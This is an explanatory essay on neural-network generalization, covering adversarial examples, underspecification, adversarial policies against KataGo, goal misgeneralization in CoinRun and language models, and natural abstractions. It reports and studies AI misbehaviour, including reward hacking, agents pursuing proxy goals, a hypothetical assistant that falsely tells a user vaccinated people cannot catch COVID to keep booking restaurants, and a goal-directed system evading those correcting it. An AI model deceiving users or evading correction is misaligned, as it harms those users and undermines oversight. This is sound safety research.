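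Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that the original images are unreliable. People often disagreed about which texture these images showed. With cleaner images, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which is effectively no preference. They also object to the score, because a network that recognizes 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80 and 20 percent. They also criticize Burgert and colleagues for relying on relative measures.

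So the claim that these networks rely mainly on texture is probably wrong, or at least much too strong. Older networks did depend on small details to a different degree than people do. But CLIP has no body, and training on images with descriptions was apparently enough to give it a humanlike profile on this test. This is evidence against the human-difference claim for everyday photographs, but it is limited, because two systems can lose the same share of their accuracy by failing on different pictures.

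### Patterns people cannot see

The difference from people is much clearer with adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network get them wrong. In a famous case, a network recognized a panda in a picture but classified it as a gibbon after a tiny change to the picture.

Many researchers regarded such errors as flukes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they come from patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image x, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The label y is +1 or −1, say for cat and dog. A feature is useful if it goes with the label on average, and robust if it still does after the worst change δ that the rules allow:

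- useful: the average of y·f(x) is above zero
- robust: the average of the lowest value that y·f(x + δ) can take is above zero

Suppose one feature measures the ears and another a faint pattern in the pixels, and both are +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, so both are perfectly useful. Suppose also that a permitted change can shift the ear feature by at most 0.2 but can shift the pixel feature by 3. Then y·f is still at least 0.8 for the ear feature, which indicates the right animal, but it can fall to −2 for the pixel feature, which then indicates the wrong one. Ordinary training favors both features equally because it does not take such changes into account.

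To show that such fragile features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They picked a random category for each picture and altered the picture slightly until a trained network put it in that category. They then labeled each altered picture with its new category and trained a new network on only these pictures. Almost all of them look mislabeled to a person, who might see a dog labeled "cat". The new network correctly classified 63.3 percent of unaltered photographs, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing.

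In a harder version, the wrong label depended on the right one, as if every dog were labeled "cat". The features people see in the pictures then consistently indicated the wrong answer, but the network still got 43.7 percent right.

Eric Wallace objected that the wrong labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so that network's knowledge might have leaked into the new one. Ilyas and colleagues conceded this but replied that the knowledge could only have passed through the fragile features, which was their point.

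Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with different designs and training data. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to separately trained networks tending to learn the same fragile features. If so, these networks respond to a shared similarity that people do not see, which counts against the claim that networks differ from one another and in favor of the claim that they differ from humans. Ilyas and colleagues write that such features look like a defect only by a "human-selected notion of similarity".

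The 2019 experiments established that predictive but fragile features exist, but researchers still disagree about how many adversarial examples these features explain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features are less alien than they seem, because they respond to small parts of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test of whether these features are as useful as ordinary ones. If they are, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one set of weights.

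In 2020, the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether such features are mistakes or real patterns, and suggested a third possibility, that some are artifacts, which arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. An artifact can carry real information but mislead anyone who does not know where it comes from. The Doppler effect, for example, makes the pitch of a train's horn seem to drop as the train passes, although the horn itself has not changed. Someone who does not know about the effect will draw a false conclusion, but weather forecasters use it to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

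Buckner connects this with Goodman's "grue" and Quine's reply. If evolution gave us our sense of which features are natural, the fragile features are unnatural for us but not necessarily useless. Some birds, for example, see real colors in plumage that we cannot. Buckner speculates that networks may predict how proteins fold so well because they follow patterns too complicated for people to grasp.

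Buckner suggests distinguishing artifacts from patterns in the world by training networks of many different designs and checking which features they all find. Adversarial examples carry over between networks, which is some evidence that they reflect patterns in the world. But networks with enough in common could share an artifact, just as all human eyes are subject to certain illusions. Buckner also points out that whether something counts as an artifact may depend on what we use it for. A feature that helps to sort photographs may be unreliable when someone wants to fool the sorter.

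### One hundred copies of BERT

To test the network-disagreement claim, one can train many networks on the same examples and see whether they agree on new ones. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) did this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, training 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples.

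On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and they mostly gave the same answers. Two networks that are each wrong in about 16 percent of cases could differ in up to 32 percent, but on average a pair differed in only about 7 percent. Some of this agreement was on wrong answers, and all 100 copies got the same 526 of the 9,815 test cases wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used a harder test, designed so that certain rules of thumb would fail. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same words. Accuracy on such examples ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

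Guessing would have given 50 percent, so a copy that scores 0 is applying a rule without exception. It judges that a sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other, like the pupil who counts regions when the teacher wants doubling. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how later researchers divided the 100 copies into those that used grammar with some success and those that mostly matched words. The two groups had ended up in separate valleys, if one pictures training as a walk downhill toward fewer errors.

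The result supports a moderate form of the network-disagreement claim. The copies disagreed widely on one of the six main kinds of example in the harder test, but their performance on the other five was reasonably consistent. The result also casts doubt on the remedy that the Dreyfus brothers proposed. These networks had as much shared instruction as networks can have, since they all began as the same pretrained model, yet they still learned different rules.

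BERT is tiny by current standards, and today's language models should have no trouble with the example of the doctor and the lawyer, so the percentages are out of date. The method is still useful. Developers can hardly afford to train a leading model 100 times, so it is difficult for them to know how much of its behavior in unusual cases is due to chance.

### When the training data do not decide

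D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different networks that score about equally well on new cases similar to the training data. If those networks behave differently on other kinds of cases, developers can't use the score to identify the good ones, and which network they get is arbitrary.

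This can happen in the mango network. Suppose every training mango has equal color and softness values, and the buyer's rating equals them too, so a mango with color 0.6 and softness 0.6 gets a rating of 0.6. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give perfect answers for these mangoes. Since the two inputs are always equal, training changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays what it was at the start.

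A network that starts with a color weight of 0.7 and a softness weight of 0.1 therefore ends with 0.8 and 0.2. If the starting weights are swapped, it ends with 0.2 and 0.8. Both networks are perfect on the familiar fruit. For a ripe green mango with color 0 and softness 0.9, the color-heavy network gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the softness-heavy one gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so whether the mango counts as good depends on the random starting weights.

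D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the data favor the wrong rule. For example, doctors had marked suspicious spots on patients' skin with ink, and a network trained on the photographs learned to use the ink to diagnose cancer. The ink reflected the doctors' judgment, which might rest on information missing from the photograph, so a network had to use the ink to get the best possible score on these data. Every well-trained copy would therefore have the same fault. With underspecification, training may produce a good network, but nothing in the procedure selects for one.

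Retraining a network from different random starts helps distinguish shortcut learning from underspecification. If the copies all fail in the same way, the data are probably the cause, and if they fail differently, the task was underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues made this comparison for image recognition, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records. They used stress tests, such as comparing groups of patients, adding noise to pictures or changing one detail of a sentence. In all four areas, networks with equivalent scores on ordinary tests performed differently on the stress tests, depending on arbitrary choices such as the random start.

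Developers can add such tests and reject the networks that fail them, but this narrows the choice only for conditions that somebody thought to test. The problem arises whenever a procedure selects networks only by their performance on familiar cases, regardless of their size or when they were built.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Unintended rules can persist even in systems that outperform humans. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The programs won more than 97 percent of the games by steering KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, although they did not play Go well themselves.

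Several details suggest a systematic flaw rather than isolated errors. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without adjustment. Human experts could learn it and beat the programs consistently without a computer's help. The weakness also persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. Apparently these programs evaluated some positions by a standard that works in nearly all normal games but fails in positions that normal opponents have no reason to create. Later versions may be less vulnerable, but the 2022 programs had this flaw even though they were already superhuman.

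KataGo is a case of the possibility raised by the chess example, a player that groups positions in its own way and still wins. Its odd judgments did not keep it from becoming superhuman, which is further evidence against the incompetence claim. It could have kept beating every ordinary opponent without anyone learning of the flaw. When someone did exploit the flaw, KataGo lost the game, so the failure was at least easy to see.

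## Goal misgeneralization, or skill that carries over while the goal does not

KataGo was still playing to win when it blundered. A system can also keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and their standard example is an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game.

An agent here is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its designers train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent based on the results of its actions and makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

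### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game that tests whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of each level, and the only reward is a single coin at the far right. Obstacles, some of them moving, kill the character on contact. A computer generates as many different levels as needed for training, so memorizing a series of jumps doesn't help.

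Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always led to the same reward.

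The team also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly improved the results, and larger shares helped more. Judging these results requires knowing how often an agent would touch the coin by accident on its way to the right. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of the altered levels, while a program that blindly moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.5 percent. The small difference could come from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

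### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues say that an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in new conditions because it still acts capably but seems to pursue a different reward. They call the reward it was meant to pursue R and the one it seems to pursue R′. In CoinRun, R is for touching the coin and R′ is for reaching the right-hand end. To make "acts capably" exact, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes:

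p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Goal misgeneralization can be defined by comparing two probabilities of the path an agent takes. The first is the probability of the path if something with a goal produced it, averaged over many possible goals. The second is its probability if a device produced it, where a device is a fixed set of reactions to what is nearby. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if the first probability is larger on average and the intended reward is low.

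*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that also covers systems trained in other ways. A system meets the definition if, in the new situation, it is capable of what the intended goal requires but its behavior fits some other goal instead. "Capable" means that a little further training or a suitable prompt would bring out the right behavior much faster than learning it from scratch. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

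Three other failures can look much the same to an observer. The examples below use CoinRun, but only the last describes the actual experiment.

| Failure | Example | Is the reward correct? | Does the skill survive? | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly specified reward | Designers reward distance instead of coins, and the agent runs past the coin | No | Yes | High |
| Reward hacking | A bug gives a reward for every touch of the coin, and the agent hops on it forever | No | Yes | High |
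| Loss of skill | The agent gets stuck when the picture is upside down | Yes | No | Low |
| Goal misgeneralization | The agent runs past a coin that has moved | Yes | Yes | Low |

Designers can find the fault by examining the reward in the first two cases, but not in the last, where they would find nothing wrong with it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the failures can also combine, since a system may receive an imperfect goal and then generalize it badly.

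### Following the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues designed most of their examples to show the effect, but they found one in an existing agent. This agent had to visit colored spheres in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, following an order that changed every time. During training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the order after the partner disappeared.

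The researchers then supplied a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent received a penalty for each wrong sphere and could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following and try another order. It kept following the partner, skillfully avoiding the obstacles, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck and lost much less reward.

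In another of their examples, an agent collected apples, avoided monsters, and could pick up shields that destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. It trained in episodes of only 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around. In longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters, which created conditions unfamiliar from training, and then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so a learned goal can be partly right. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps, which included times without monsters, did not have this problem.

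### Goals that training cannot tell apart

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) precisely define the condition behind these failures, which they call goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviors are best for both in every condition that training includes. The ambiguity is dangerous if, outside those conditions, whatever is best for one goal is very bad for the other.

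CoinRun allows any number of such goals. Suppose an agent heads for the point

coin + w × (end − coin)

where "coin" and "end" are distances from the start. With w = 0 it goes to the coin, and with w = 1 it goes to the end of the level. In training the coin is at the end, so the second part is zero and every value of w leads to the same place. Now take a new level that is 100 steps long, with the coin at step 40. An agent with w = 0 stops at 40, one with w = 1 at 100, and one with w = 0.5 at 70, where there is nothing at all.

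The number w does the same work here as c did in the formula for continuing 2, 4, 8. Goal-environment ambiguity is therefore Dreyfus's underdetermination claim applied to goals, with training levels in place of examples and goals in place of rules. Friedl and colleagues use the word "underdetermined" themselves, for a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label in training is right, the model may learn to predict which code is correct or which code a human engineer would call correct, and the two differ when a bug is too subtle for the engineer. (They go on to prove a limit on training systems to report what they know.)

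They also prove that if training may produce any agent that is fully capable in the training conditions, and those conditions are ambiguous in the dangerous way, then training may produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal. The proof shows only that this is possible, and actual training procedures favor some goals over others. Langosco and colleagues expect them to favor proxies that are easier to detect than the real goal or that agents can achieve more often. In one of their games, agents were rewarded only for opening chests, but each chest needed a key. Agents trained on levels with few keys kept collecting them in levels that had far more than they could use.

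It isn't always obvious which generalization is wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of the trials that counted. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, and the agent's training was consistent with both.

### Predicting what an agent will pursue

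If training favors some goals, it may be possible to predict which. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each object had a color and a shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal object and others on two in sequence, and some mazes contained a second object that brought no reward. The researchers then tested every agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first. Some of the colors and shapes had not appeared in the agents' training goals.

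The agents' choices in such pairs were quite orderly, even though training had not taught them how to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the difference between two objects' scores determines how often the agent picks one over the other. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

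They then tried to predict choices from an agent's training history alone. Their model represents an agent by ten numbers, compared with 4.8 million weights in the agent's network, and simulates how training changes them. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7 percent of cases, or 79.0 percent excluding runs in which the agent reached neither object. These figures come from the agents used to fit the model. For agents with other training histories, Brown and Young report an error of 0.153, only slightly above the 0.151 for the fitted agents and far below the 0.368 from treating all outcomes as equally likely.

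The fitted model contains an "object similarity metric", which puts numbers on the similarity Dreyfus was talking about by measuring how much training on one object raises the value of another. For an agent that starts out valuing nothing and trains on a red cross, the published numbers imply that a blue cross gets about 63 percent of the red cross's value and a red ring about 25 percent. Shape generally influenced these agents more than color did, whereas the agent that preferred the yellow gem had followed color. The two experiments used different networks and objects, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible for the contrast.

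Agents trained to seek one object and then another usually still valued features of the first. A version of the model that used only the last stage of training was clearly less accurate, at 77.3 percent. This could matter for language models, which also go through several stages of training, but Brown and Young tested only one kind of network in one kind of maze. They also trained each agent from only one random start, so they did not directly measure how much two agents with the same history differ. Still, chance can't have decided most of the choices, because the training history predicted them so well.

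### Looking for the levels that matter

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if training includes some levels where that goal conflicts with the intended one. Suppose the goals conflict in 1 percent of levels, and an agent with the wrong goal loses one point in each of those and nothing elsewhere. Its average loss is 0.01, so training that ends once an agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average can produce this agent. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that training for the highest average reward can produce a misgeneralizing agent whenever the share of conflicting levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

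They propose to judge an agent by its regret instead:

regret in a level = best possible reward − reward the agent gets

A second program looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. The aim is to make the largest regret as small as possible, hence "minimax". In the example, the second program would pick only the conflicting levels, where the agent loses a full point, so training could not end with the agent still losing that point. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent within 0.02 of the best by this standard is also within 0.02 of the best possible reward on any mix of levels from the same collection.

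Practical methods only approximate this. In one test, a mouse had to find cheese that was nearly always in the corner of a maze. Standard training taught the mouse to head for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of training levels. All the regret-based methods taught it to find the cheese when only 1 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The strongest method worked in all three test environments even when the intended goal and the proxy goal conflicted in only 0.001 percent of levels, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible reward in each level. Without that calculation, it estimated regret badly and did worse than standard training in a game with keys and chests.

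The guarantee assumes that designers can generate the conflicting levels and that the reward is correct in them. It is consistent with the underdetermination claim, because those levels are the further examples that settle the choice between the goals. Designers can easily provide such examples when the goal is to reach cheese, but this is harder for goals such as avoiding harm, where people often disagree about the unusual cases. The theorem also doesn't cover situations outside the collection of levels.

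### A more worrying objection than Dreyfus's

The safety argument includes Dreyfus's claim that training examples don't determine how a system will generalize, but not his claim that the system will be incompetent. The CoinRun agent, for example, navigates the level very well but ends up in the wrong place.

The safety version is more worrying for that reason. Langosco and colleagues note that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a capable one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Progress in AI will not necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is good. If its model of what is good is biased, improving its model of the world makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong thing.

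Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always met her friends in restaurants, so the goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" led to the same actions. During the pandemic she asks for a video call. An assistant whose goal is to book restaurants tries to talk her out of it, and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. To do this, it has to understand people well, including what she wants and what would change her mind, which Dreyfus's "hopelessly stupid" network could not have done.

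### Goals or habits

One objection is that the CoinRun agent had no goal, only a habit of moving right. Some of the evidence supports this. The agent consisted of an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor passed through all 114 times it got there and kept moving right. The two parts had therefore learned different things, and no single goal explains both. The team also did not calculate the comparison between agents and devices for CoinRun. They checked it only on artificial paths in a simple grid, where it correctly separated paths toward an old goal from aimless wandering.

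A habit of moving in one direction can't explain the mazes, though. Agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner also reached that corner in new mazes, where they had to get around different walls. Brown and Young's agents also chose consistently between objects in combinations they had never seen. Still, learned attractions to certain colors and shapes would produce such choices, and theories of conditioning in animals partly inspired Brown and Young's model.

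The definition by Shah and colleagues doesn't depend on whether we call this a goal, and an agent that follows a bad guide collects the same penalties either way. The difference matters when someone intervenes. A system that is merely attracted to certain things will fail if its usual route no longer works, but a system that plans toward a goal can look for another route, perhaps one that evades the people trying to correct it. The game experiments show that a system can keep its skill without keeping the intended goal, but they are weak evidence that a system will make long-term plans for the wrong goal.

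### From mazes to language models

Another objection is that small agents in toy worlds are weak evidence about language models. Shah and colleagues concede part of this, since examples designed to show an effect can't establish how common it is. But one of their examples is a language model, Gopher, with 280 billion weights. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions with two unknown letters, in which the computer asked for each value before answering. When a user asked for 6 + 2, Gopher asked, "What's 6?" It had apparently picked up the goal of asking at least one question first. Gopher is long out of date and this mistake is harmless, but the mistake occurred without a maze or reinforcement learning.

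Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced a more striking failure in newer language models. They taught a small model to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly if they are labeled A and refuses if they are labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labeled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40 to 63 percent, while accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40 percent to zero. Only answering as Alice earned rewards, so training had made the model answer as Alice nearly every time.

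The model had not lost the ability to answer. In one variation, instead of refusing, the characters gave the letter after the correct one, which requires knowing the correct answer. Training on one label again damaged performance on the other. The effect also appeared in a model with 27 billion weights. But Barzdukas and colleagues had planted the two characters, and they say that natural failures may not look like this. Their experiment shows that rewarding correct answers can make a language model worse at the same task under another label, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training does so. Unintended generalization also occurs in less artificial cases, including the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow further training, which *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses alongside goal misgeneralization.

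The biggest difference between the CoinRun agent and a language model is how much each has learned before it is trained on a task. The CoinRun agent started with random weights, and a coin was only a pattern of pixels that always appeared beside a wall. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about coins, and its developers can tell it in words to collect them. That should make the intended goal much easier to learn, as long as the model's concept of a coin applies to the same things as ours.

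## The natural abstractions hypothesis

Whether a model's concept of a coin matches ours depends on how the model generalizes. Dreyfus thought that people generalize alike largely because they have similar bodies. In his natural abstractions hypothesis, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposes instead that the structure of the world makes some concepts far more useful than others, so most capable learners will arrive at largely the same ones, whatever bodies they have.

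In AXRP's *15* (2022), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, Wentworth starts from a puzzle Dreyfus would have recognized. A baby can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples, although countless rules fit them. There are 16 possible pictures made of four black or white pixels, and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort them into apples and other things. Each label rules out half of the remaining ways, so a learner with no preference among them would need labels for all 16 pictures. For one-megabyte photographs, Wentworth estimates that such a learner would need about 2 to the power of a million labels. Like Quine, he concludes that the baby must already favor some ways of sorting, and he thinks it favors those that fit the world.

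Dreyfus could explain the baby equally well, since the baby and the adult who says "apple" have similar bodies. Testing the two explanations against each other requires learners without human bodies. CLIP, the image network that came close to people in its reliance on shape and texture, has no human body, but it learned from human descriptions. Its success could therefore come mostly from the shared instruction that the Dreyfus brothers recommended rather than from the structure of the world. Wentworth's hypothesis goes further, implying that even a learner never exposed to human words would form many of our concepts.

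### What matters at a distance

Wentworth set out the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) as three claims, which he calls abstractability, convergence and human-compatibility:

- The world allows compact summaries of whatever matters at a distance.
- A wide variety of learners find and use roughly the same summaries.
- These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

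For example, a gear is made of a vast number of jostling atoms, but the angle it has turned is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Similarly, billions of things could conceivably affect a sled's speed, from its shape to the phase of the moon, yet an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets a consistent speed.

The claims can fail separately. The world might allow compact summaries that only some learners find, or networks might all settle on summaries that people have no words for. The fragile patterns behind adversarial examples may be a small example of the second case, since separately trained networks seem to share these patterns and people do not see them.

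Compact summaries are possible because most details have no predictable effect far away. Suppose people pass a yes-or-no message down a line, and each person gets it wrong 5 percent of the time. After 10 people the message is right about 67 percent of the time, and after 50 it is hardly better than a coin toss. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem generalizes this result. Over a long enough distance, the only information that survives is what every step passes on almost perfectly.

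*The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly report on his research, applies the idea to gas in a closed box. Whenever two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their motion grows. If it doubled each time, 100 collisions would multiply it by about 10³⁰. Soon an observer can predict the gas no better than someone who knows only its energy, volume and number of molecules. Wentworth argues that this is as true of an alien or a superintelligence as of a person. His reason, that nobody can measure a real gas perfectly, doesn't depend on the observer's body.

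A gas is the most favorable case, though, because energy is conserved, and nothing comparably simple determines what makes something a chair or a promise. The example shows that some concepts are natural in Wentworth's sense, but the hypothesis is about most of the concepts people use.

### The pointers problem

Alignment researchers care about this because people value things they describe in their own concepts. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth points out that people care about trees, cars and other people, not about the light that reaches their eyes or the positions of atoms. They infer that these things exist from what they see and hear. They also care about how things really are, including facts they will never learn, such as whether a stranger on another continent is happy. An AI system meant to serve these values has to work out what in the world, or in its own model of the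 world, corresponds to the human concepts. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem because our concepts seem to us to point to real things.

Human concepts sometimes refer to nothing. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy. A system that adopts this person's picture of the world will make bad predictions, because there are no ghosts, but a more accurate picture will contain nothing that "happy ghosts" could refer to. In less extreme cases, the system's picture may be better than ours and divide things up differently, so that our concept matches nothing in particular in it.

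Asking people would not solve the problem either. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and has them rank the worlds. If one world has a genocide in an obscure country, most pictures of that world will not show it, so people will rank it as highly as a peaceful one. They will give a low rank only to worlds whose news pictures show mass graves. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. The rankings fit this conclusion just as well as the conclusion that people want no genocides. This example illustrates the underdetermination claim, and more rankings of the same kind would not help.

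If the natural abstractions hypothesis is true, the problem becomes much more manageable. Trees share a pattern, so an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one, and Wentworth argues that even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice this. A capable AI system would then already have a concept close to our "tree", and its developers could look for the objects of human values among a limited number of such concepts. They would still have to find the right ones and make the system act on them. Even if the things people value are natural abstractions, values themselves may not be.

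### Two conditions for a natural latent

The hypothesis needs an exact account of which concepts are natural. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer one for latent variables, or latents for short, which are things that a model infers instead of observing directly. They call a latent Λ natural for two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), so for someone who knows Λ, neither set of observations gives any further information about the other
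- redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), so someone who has either set can work out Λ from it alone

Suppose someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. The latent is the coin's bias, its chance of landing heads. If the first batch contains 620 heads, a person who knows nothing else about the coin will expect about 620 in the second. But a person who knows that the bias is 0.6 will expect about 600 whatever happened in the first batch, so the bias satisfies mediation.

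The bias also nearly satisfies redundancy. If a coin is nearly fair, the share of heads in a batch of 1,000 flips typically differs from the bias by about √(0.25/1000), or 0.016. The difference is smaller for a more lopsided coin. Two people who each saw one batch would arrive at almost the same estimate of the bias. The table compares the bias with other things one might know about the coin.

| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
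|---|---|---|
| The bias | Yes | Nearly |
| Whether heads is likelier than tails | No | Nearly |
| The bias and the year on the coin | Yes | No |
| The complete record of the first batch | Yes | No |

If we know only that heads is more likely than tails, the bias could still be 0.55 or 0.95, so the first batch would still help us predict the second. The year on the coin and the exact record of the first batch fail the redundancy condition, because nobody could work them out from the second batch. The bias contains exactly what the two batches have in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, in general, a natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation and the largest that satisfies redundancy.

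They expect learners to favor natural latents for this reason. A system that can pass on only a little information should tend to keep the smallest summary that still lets it predict one thing from another. A system that has to cope with missing or faulty inputs should tend to track whatever many inputs reveal. These expectations are plausible, but the mathematics does not prove them.

Natural latents do not always exist. The same coin that has one when each batch is a long series of flips has none when each batch is a single flip and every bias is equally likely beforehand. If one flip lands heads, the chance that the other does too rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the bias still explains why. But no one can work out the bias from a single flip, and nothing else satisfies both conditions.

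### When one agent's concept determines another's

Quine observed that two theories can make exactly the same predictions and yet have completely different internal structures. Even perfect agreement on predictions, then, seems to leave the choice of concepts open. Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem identifies an exception. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same observations, and the theorem makes three assumptions:

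- Alice and Bob divide the observations into the same two parts.
- They make the same predictions about these parts.
- Each uses a latent that satisfies mediation.

Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, meaning that anyone who knows the value of his could work out the value of hers. According to the theorem, she can be sure of this, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

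To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose that Bob's latent did not determine Alice's. For some value of his, hers might then be either "high" or "low", say with equal chances. Alice's latent satisfies redundancy, so each part of the observations is enough to determine its value. Bob's satisfies mediation, so the two parts are independent once his latent is known. Half the time, then, one part would give "high" and the other "low". But both parts must give the same value, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's.

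Alice has no such guarantee if her latent isn't natural. Bob might use the complete record of the first part as his latent, which always satisfies mediation, as it did for the coin. For his latent to determine Alice's, hers must be recoverable from the first part alone. He might also use the record of the second part, so hers must be recoverable from that alone too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

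Real latents meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Wentworth and Lorell measure the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. In their example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and asks whether most of the flips in a batch were heads. Someone who sees only the other batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, if every bias is equally likely beforehand. The average is this low because the answer is in real doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, as about 6 percent of biases are. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer.

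Suppose Alice thinks about the coin's bias, while Bob has no concept of bias and describes the coin's shape and how the flipping machine works. If Bob's description satisfies mediation, it must also determine the bias, at least approximately, so Alice's statement that the bias is 0.6 can be translated into Bob's terms. Translation from Bob's terms into Alice's isn't guaranteed, because his description may contain much that she has no words for. But if both latents are natural, each determines the other.

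The proof doesn't depend on what Alice and Bob are made of, so the theorem is a serious reply to the human-difference claim. The theorem tolerates small failures of mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions, and agents who generalize differently make different predictions about new cases. It therefore shows that agents who expect the same observations can't differ in certain concepts, but it leaves open whether a network and a person will expect the same observations in out-of-distribution cases.

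### Containing a concept without using it

One agent's latent can also determine another's even when it is impractical to work out the second from the first. The clues of a Sudoku determine its solution, but someone still has to solve it, and some other kinds of puzzle would take longer to solve than anyone could wait. Similarly, a network's internal activity might determine what we mean by "harm", but in a form that neither we nor the rest of the network could use.

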